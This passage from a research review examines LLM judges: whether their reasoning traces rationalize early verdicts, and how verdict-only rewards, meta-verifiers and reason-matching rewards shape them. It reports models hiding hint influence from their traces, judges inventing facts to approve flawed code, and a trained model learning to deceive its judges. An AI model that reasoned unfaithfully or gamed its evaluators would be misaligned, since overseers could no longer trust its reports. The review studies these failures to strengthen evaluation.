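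|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 90% | 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 78% | 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

On anachronisms, the written reasoning seems unnecessary, since it hardly improved accuracy and removing it changed almost no answers. But falsifying the reasoning changed 70% of the answers, so the model had an early answer that could still change.

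The sport questions show why a high AUC is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't affect the answer. The probe predicted the answers very well, yet removing the reasoning changed half of them. A probe that detects whether a sentence is plausible will predict the answers of any model that is usually right, however the model reaches them. This was the most extreme case, but in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers.

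Steering along w flipped answers more often than unrelated pushes did, and some of the resulting traces were plain rationalizations. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. However, in a sample of 200 flipped answers, an AI grader found that 54% combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so steering often just damaged the reasoning. The researchers also applied the push to every token, including those that state the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly.

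The most relevant result for judges with large thinking budgets comes from GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. The probe did considerably worse on this model for every task except anachronisms, and steering barely changed its answers even on that task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests that reasoning models work out their answers largely in the trace. The result covers only one model and one steering method, but it is a reason not to assume that judges that think at length decide as early as small question-answering models do. The type of task probably matters too. Comparing an answer with a key may resemble spotting an anachronism, while checking a proof is closer to logical deduction.

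### Detecting the influence of a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked directly for motivated reasoning. Three models (Qwen3-8B with thinking on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, first without a hint, then once for each option with a hint pointing to it. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a metadata tag marking that option as correct.

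Mirtaheri and Belkin count a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and as aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. For the expert and metadata hints, they discarded traces that mentioned the hint, so the remaining traces contained no open admission of using it.

Before the models wrote any reasoning, a probe of their activations separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. At the narrower task of distinguishing motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model given the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano for all three models, though by less for Llama. The activations therefore held evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano did not detect, though a stronger model might have detected more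 of it.

An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 also leaves a good deal unpredicted when the trace begins, and the probe may be detecting uncertainty rather than a plan to defend the hint, since a model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to follow a suggestion. The results across tasks would fit that explanation, because hints often changed answers to common-sense questions and changed them least on algebra, where the models could calculate the answer. The most effective hint was the earlier reply, much as prior commitment makes people defend a conclusion.

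In one case, Mirtaheri and Belkin gave Qwen general-knowledge questions with an expert's opinion as a hint, and used a probe on one of its middle layers to identify which option the expert had favoured. The probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning trace, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Rationalization would be expected to produce this pattern, but probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model had not followed it, so a return to the hint doesn't show that the model followed it.

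Both studies test models answering questions rather than judging answers. Early commitment may be rarer in judges, which can check a candidate answer as they read it, or judges may commit early by accepting the answer as soon as they see it.

### Inside the judges

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) intervened on 41 judges. They copied activations into one layer from a run on a different input and looked for the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict. In the median judge, that layer was 58% of the way through the model. Standard decoding methods could not read the verdict directly until 91% of the way through. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the verdict could be flipped at an earlier layer than it could be decoded.

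Layers are stages in computing a single token, so this result does not show when a judge decides during a trace of thousands of tokens, or whether it decides early and then justifies the decision. The 58% figure also comes from judges that compared two answers. When judges scored a single answer, the format in which leniency can appear, the verdict formed only in the last tenth of the layers.

The same study tested whether a judge's activations contain the right information even when its verdict is wrong. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people 46% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed 85% of the time, and 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. However, the researchers trained the probe on human labels and leave open whether the judges used any of this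 information. On two sets of answers that judges scored one at a time, the probe had no clear advantage over the judges' own scores. The study therefore does not support the idea that a judge that approves a flawed answer has detected the flaw internally.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked judges a second question and found a gap between what they recognized and the verdicts they gave. The judges checked factual claims against supplied evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four recent judges gave a one-sided verdict 21–48% of the time, although the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. An earlier panel of three judges answered that the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, with an average confidence of 96%,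 even though the evidence included an exception for some patients with lung disease.

Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence conflicted. The two judges whose answers passed the study's validity checks reported a conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had wrongly settled, and in fewer than 12% of those they had settled correctly. They could evidently detect most of the conflicts, but their verdicts did not reflect them.

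This resembles the discounting of evidence in the drift model, but long deliberation can't have caused it, because Xu switched the judges' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. The second question may also have helped by directing attention to the conflict. Fox and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they asked a judge about one specific fact instead of the whole clinical note.

### How judges come to approve wrong answers

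*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contains the most detailed analysis of judges' written verdicts. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a weaker model judged the solution. Depending on the condition, the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it, or the solution with arguments from both the proposer and a critic that could agree or disagree. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another.

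Claude Opus then read the verdicts and labelled how each judge had reasoned. In 89–100% of false approvals on the puzzles, the judge accepted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's worked examples without testing whether the rule was right. One judge approved a grid with 165 wrong cells because it matched the proposer's description of the pattern. Checking that description against the third training example would have exposed the mistake.

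On the programming tasks, the two weakest judges took shortcuts in 92–100% of their false approvals, typically by restating the proposer's claims as if they had verified them. Across all the judges, 35–70% of false approvals on these tasks came after the judge had run only test cases that already appeared in the discussion. In one of these, the judge traced the three sample inputs from the problem and one trivial case, marked each result correct, and approved a program that failed six of its ten hidden tests.

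The judges mostly checked too little. Their checks were real but could hardly have failed, and there is little sign that they found faults and argued them away. The effect of adding a critic supports this reading. When Qwen3.5-35B judged programs alongside the proposer's defence, it approved about 61% of the flawed ones. With a critic it approved about 33%, and its false-alarm rate stayed just under 5%. These rates, which are calculated from the published shares, imply that d' rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. The judge used the critic's objections to build new tests, whereas a judge determined to approve could have explained them away. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the study's overall score was only about half as large.

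Some false approvals do look like rationalization. In one case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, replied with a table that listed zero as a special case the program handled, though the code contained no such case. It then approved the program with 99% confidence. This judge also did less checking of its own when a critic was present, apparently because it treated the criticism as one more opinion to summarize.

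In the drift model, a judge that reruns the proposer's examples lowers p, the chance that a step turns up a sign of a fault. Over a long trace, this can have much the same effect as rationalization. Extra time helps only if the judge tries something the proposer didn't.

Elasky and colleagues found reasoning they call rationalization, but mainly in false alarms, where it appeared in 67–100% of cases. In one false alarm, the proposer and the critic agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. The researchers suspect that an instruction to construct an independent counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one.

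Their definition is broader than the one used here, however, because it covers any plausible argument for a wrong verdict, whether or not the judge favoured that verdict beforehand. For example, a judge might reject a correct grid because it misread the puzzle and derived a slightly wrong rule, without having favoured rejection from the start. False alarms on the puzzles were also rare in most conditions, so some of the percentages are based on very few cases.

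The labels are uncertain. Claude Opus used a different questionnaire for each type of error, so it knew in advance which verdicts were wrong, and no person checked its work. Large contrasts between judges are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Brown and colleagues mostly found over-trust after adequate investigation, but their judges had been given a verdict that contradicted their own, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

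### Longer traces and lower marks

If judges used long traces mainly to defend good marks, longer traces should go with higher scores. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the score for judges of translations and summaries. The table gives the results. A negative value means the judge tended to write more about texts to which it gave lower scores.

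| Judge | Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | −0.47 | −0.21 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | −0.41 | −0.19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Llama 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Five of the six judges wrote more about texts they scored low. For the sixth, length and score were almost unrelated. People in Taber and Lodge's experiments likewise spent their extra effort on arguments they rated poorly.

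The result counts against the idea that judges usually reason at length to defend a good mark, but it has simpler explanations than careful scrutiny. The translation judges had to list every error and rate its severity, which takes more words when there are more errors. Longer texts also take longer to read and have room for more mistakes, and the correlations aren't adjusted for text length. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variation, so some individual traces could still defend a good mark at length.

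Larionov and colleagues also tested the effect of thinking time more directly, by comparing o3-mini's scores with human ratings at each effort level. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.47 at low effort to 0.58 at high effort for English–German translations, and from 0.49 to 0.57 for Chinese–English ones. It hardly changed for Hebrew–English translations or for summaries.

### Long traces and hard cases

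A judge's past verdicts may show more errors after long traces even if long thinking helps. Suppose a judge gets 95% of easy candidates right after a short trace. On hard candidates, it would get 60% right after a short trace, but it thinks longer and gets 70% right. Its record will show 95% accuracy for short traces and 70% for long ones, although the extra thinking prevented errors.

Research on overthinking tries to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, again as answerers rather than judges. With no length imposed, one of them, DeepSeek-R1-32B, was right 52% of the time when its reasoning ran to 8,000–10,000 tokens and 47% when it ran to 12,000–16,000. That whole decline could be due to harder problems producing longer reasoning, so the study also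 controlled the length, either by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop too soon.

On the same 60 competition problems, R1's accuracy rose from 38% at 2,000 tokens to 56% at 12,000, then fell to 55% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. On 198 science questions, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions. Results were best at about 1,000 tokens on easy mathematics problems and at about 7,500 on the hardest. These results clearly show diminishing returns, but they are only thin evidence that using more tokens lowers accuracy.

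Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from a right answer to a wrong one outnumbered changes from wrong to right. The counts behind this claim can't be correct as described. They supposedly cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so they should shrink as the starting budget rises, but the number of right-to-wrong changes grows from 31 to 83.

They read 80 cases in which R1 abandoned a correct answer, and in 54 of them it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In one, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had begun to raise concerns about boundary cases, and it changed the answer to 198. Such second-guessing is almost the reverse of rationalization. Adding "Wait" may have encouraged it, since the word expresses doubt. A judge with the same habit might dismiss a fault it had correctly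 identified, or begin to doubt a sound proof it had rightly accepted.

Further reasoning can also just confirm the first answer, and this seems to be common with judges. In the proof-grading study described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 95% of its verdicts when it used about four times as much reasoning. When Elasky and colleagues added a round of argument after the critic's first statement, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases in the three pairs of models for which debate helped. Both comparisons use separate runs, so they don't show when a judge settles on its verdict within a trace.

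### What a trace can prove

A reader can check a trace's claims against the candidate. GPT-OSS-20B's claim about the special case for zero is false regardless of what happened inside the model, and that is enough to reject its argument. A trace that describes a fault and then excuses it can also show that the judge detected the fault. It doesn't show that the excuse caused the approval, because the judge might have approved the candidate without writing the excuse. This limitation applies to the defensive traces that Andrade and colleagues found.

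If a judge's written reasoning doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the judge ignored it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which models that used a hint said so in fewer than 20% of cases. A judge may likewise be swayed by an author's confident tone, or notice a gap in a proof, without mentioning it. The same paper describes work by Arcuschin and others, who asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models' yes-or-no answers were systematically biased, and the models wrote reasoning to justify them. Each piece of reasoning might look sound alone, so the bias is visible only when the answers are compared.

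A better way to test whether reasoning matters is to change it, as the researchers did when they replaced Gemma's reasoning with dots or a falsified version. They could stop a judge's trace at several points and ask for a verdict each time. If the judge approved a flawed proof after the first hundred tokens and at every later point, the rest of the trace did not cause the approval. They could also delete an early remark such as "this looks correct" and let the judge continue from there. If the judge then found the fault more often, the remark had influenced its search. None of the studies of judges in this section runs either test.

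## Experiments that train judges to reason

Longer thinking helped some judges in the earlier experiments but did little for others. Training may explain part of the difference, because a model tends to use extra tokens in whatever way was rewarded in training. If training rewards only a judge's verdict, it doesn't directly penalize careless or one-sided reasoning.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

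In reinforcement learning, a judge practises on candidates for which the developer already knows the correct verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, describe a typical recipe. The judge writes several traces for the same task, each ending in a verdict. A program gives a trace a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The training method then compares each trace with the others in its group:

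A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the trace's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the words of a trace more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six of eight traces reach the correct verdict, A is 0.58 for each of those six and −1.73 for each of the other two.

The formula doesn't take the judge's reasons into account. A trace that rejects a flawed proof because of an invented fault gets the same 0.58 as one that quotes the real error, and a trace that approves a sound proof with empty praise gets as much as one that checks every line. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Judging the Justification* that a judge's expected reward is just its probability of giving the correct verdict, so two judges that are right equally often get the same expected reward, however different their reasons.

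Rewarding only a judge's verdicts can still improve its reasons indirectly. A judge that invents faults will sometimes invent them in sound work and lose reward, so over thousands of candidates, real checking should earn more. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate recorded speech, found that rewarding verdicts alone could make the evidence judges cited more specific and accurate. It also found persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts.

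Rewarding verdicts can also move the judge's threshold. In the signal detection model, a judge maximizes its accuracy by setting

c = ln(S / F) / d'

where S and F are the shares of sound and flawed candidates in its training set. For the invented short-thinking judge with a d' of 1.53, a set that is 80% sound makes the best c 0.91. The judge would then catch 44% of flawed candidates, down from 60%. Training could therefore make a judge more lenient without any rationalization, simply because most of its practice material was sound.

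### Checking the faults that a judge reports

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to close the gap for judges of mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The judge had to describe any problems it found and then give a score. Its reward depended on how close its score s′ was to the expert's score s:

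R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Shao and colleagues recognized that a judge could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the faults. They therefore had experts rate the judge's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. The new reward multiplies the parts together:

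R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The table applies the published rules to a proof that an expert scored 0.5, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Judge's response | Reward without the second check | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0.5 and reports a real fault | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0.5 and reports one real and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 |
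| Scores it 0.5 and reports only invented faults | 1 | 0 |
| Scores it 1 and reports no faults | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second check raised the average quality rating of the judge's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out of training, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and the training reward, so part of the gain could come from the judge learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

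The new reward could also encourage leniency. A judge that suspects a minor error but can't find it now gets a higher reward for approving the proof than for guessing a score of 0.5 and inventing a reason, which used to be its best option. The unchanged accuracy suggests that there was no large shift toward leniency, but Shao and colleagues don't report false approvals and false alarms separately.

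The second check doesn't catch unfounded defences of a proof. The meta-verifier's instructions are to ignore any praise of the proof and to accept a report of "no errors" as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious errors. Yet the judge is instructed to explain why steps it had doubted are correct after all. A judge could use that explanation to excuse a real fault, and only the reward for an accurate score would discourage this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* is therefore good evidence that training can reduce invented criticism, but it doesn't test a direct remedy for rationalized approval.

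Shao and colleagues addressed one kind of unwarranted approval. A model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer tended to call it correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They trained the proof writer with a reward weighted 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. If its proof is worthless, the writer can still earn up to 0.24 by saying so, but it earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Expert graders gave the final system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and it usually identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete.

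### Do longer traces help after training?

J1 is a family of judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on 22,000 pairs of answers, rewarding them only for correct verdicts. They made many of the worse answers by having a model respond to a distorted version of the user's request. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the candidate answers. On one large benchmark of answers whose correctness can be checked, the smaller judge's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 59.2% and the larger one's from 65.7% to 72.9%.

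These judges compared two answers, so the results don't measure leniency. Another version of J1 scores answers one at a time from 0 to 10 and is rewarded when the better answer in a pair gets the higher score. Training raised the share of pairs that the smaller version ranked correctly from 42.9% to 53.8%. Most of that gain came from a drop in ties, from 25.1% to 9.4%. If each tie counts as half a success, the share rose only from 55.5% to 58.5%. The reward also can't teach the judge where to set a pass mark, because adding two points to every score would leave the rankings unchanged.

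J1's traces settled during training at about 500 tokens for pairs of answers and 300 to 400 for single answers. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train otherwise identical judges to write longer traces.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of reasoning length. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate the reasoning of a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high effort, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how well the copies' scores agreed with the stronger judge's, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

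| Effort of the reasoning imitated | Average trace, in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Judges with longer traces tended to agree more with the reference scores, though the gains shrank as the traces grew. But the stronger judge had produced those scores at high effort, which favored the copy that imitated its high-effort reasoning. Agreement also doesn't show whether judges with longer traces caught more bad answers or raised fewer objections to good ones. Neither this experiment nor J1 shows that training a judge to think longer raises its detection rate.

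### Correct verdicts with worse reasons

Two studies from 2026 examined what happens to a judge's reasons when training rewards only its verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge picked the better of two answers but missed the reason it was better. For example, it might choose the kinder of two replies to a distressed user because that reply had bullet points. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone and rewarded another only if its verdict was correct and its reasoning matched a reference explanation. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a set of answers that people had compared.

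| Qwen3-14B | Verdict correct | Share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason | Verdict and reason both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Rewarding this judge for its verdicts made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. The same happened on two other benchmarks. But with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong reasons changed by only one or two points and fell on one benchmark, so this training doesn't always make reasons worse. The measurements also depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. A judge may have a valid reason that the reference omits.

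In Lai and colleagues' results, more thinking usually went with better reasons for a judge's verdicts. With thinking, the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 that had the wrong reason fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The two versions of a model may also differ in ways other than thinking.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the clearest sign of one-sided reasoning after training. They sorted the individual reasons that judges gave for preferring one answer to another. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. After training on verdicts alone, 62% did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it, which would be rationalization. The judge may instead have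 still compared the answers but stopped writing the comparisons down, since training did not reward them.

When Wang and colleagues also rewarded reasons that matched those of human experts, one-sided praise almost disappeared. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 79.1% on a difficult benchmark, compared with 70.0% for one trained on verdicts alone. Better reasons seem to have improved the verdicts, though the experts' reasons also gave the judge information that a verdict alone doesn't contain. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

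In *Judging the Justification*, Sun and colleagues added a check for overlooked issues, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* lacks. A separate model lists the important issues without seeing the judge's reasoning, and the judge's explanation loses marks if it misses them. The score also depends on whether the explanation's claims are true and support the verdict. Judges trained with these scores were more accurate on two benchmarks than judges trained on the same data with verdicts alone, by 2.7 and 3.7 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. The check could penalize an empty defence of flawed work, but the judges again compared pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether false approvals fell.

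The problem also occurs in models that aren't judges. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that training a model to act against its stated principles can produce reasoning that justifies its behavior.

### When another model trains on the judge's scores

Using a judge's scores as the reward for training another model is a harder test of the judge. Liu and colleagues trained models to write answers that various judges would score highly, and checked the answers with gpt-oss-120b. With judges that didn't reason, the judges' scores rose towards the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. With judges that reasoned at high effort, both scores rose.

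Real quality did not rise with the scores. When Liu and colleagues read more than a hundred answers from one of the models, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of doing what users asked. This small model also did well on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, scoring 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Reasoning had made the training judge better at matching gpt-oss-120b, but both were vulnerable to the same deception. Adding a warning about it to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not fix the problem.

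A judge's agreement on a fixed test also failed to predict how well it would work as a reward. A larger judge that didn't reason but had a list of criteria for each task reached an agreement of 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3. Models trained on the larger judge's scores still got worse according to gpt-oss-120b. Among the reasoning judges, the low-effort one was easier to exploit than the medium-effort one.

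Lai and colleagues saw a similar failure with two judges that were about equally accurate. RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When they used each judge to train another model, the trained model's scores from that judge rose steadily. On separate tests, however, only the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across the judges they tried, the trained models' performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of verdicts that had both the right answer and the right reason, but only 0.37 with accuracy alone. They tested only a handful of judges, so the exact figures could easily change.

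False approvals are especially harmful in this setting. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate errors built into it. The models learned almost as well as usual when the checker consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format, because they eventually switched formats. But when it consistently approved certain wrong answers, the models learned to produce more of them. In one case, the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, and within about 50 training steps it was approving almost every wrong answer. Other false approvals were rare at first but still made performance collapse. A lenient judge can therefore do much more damage in training than its initial error rate suggests.

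*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that training tolerates many judging errors. But in its legal and financial tests, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge. In a medical test, one model's answers shrank to about one token.

Developers can keep training the judge as the other model changes. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a fixed judge gave rising rewards to a model whose output had collapsed into a narrow template. A judge that trained alongside the model avoided this, but it was also a different judge from the fixed one. Shao and colleagues likewise retrained their proof judge on new proofs that were hard to assess. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labels with repeated AI checks and labelled a proof sound if no check found a confirmed fault. The labels agreed well with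 experts' judgments in spot checks, but if every check missed a fault in a proof, the next judge would have been trained to approve that proof.
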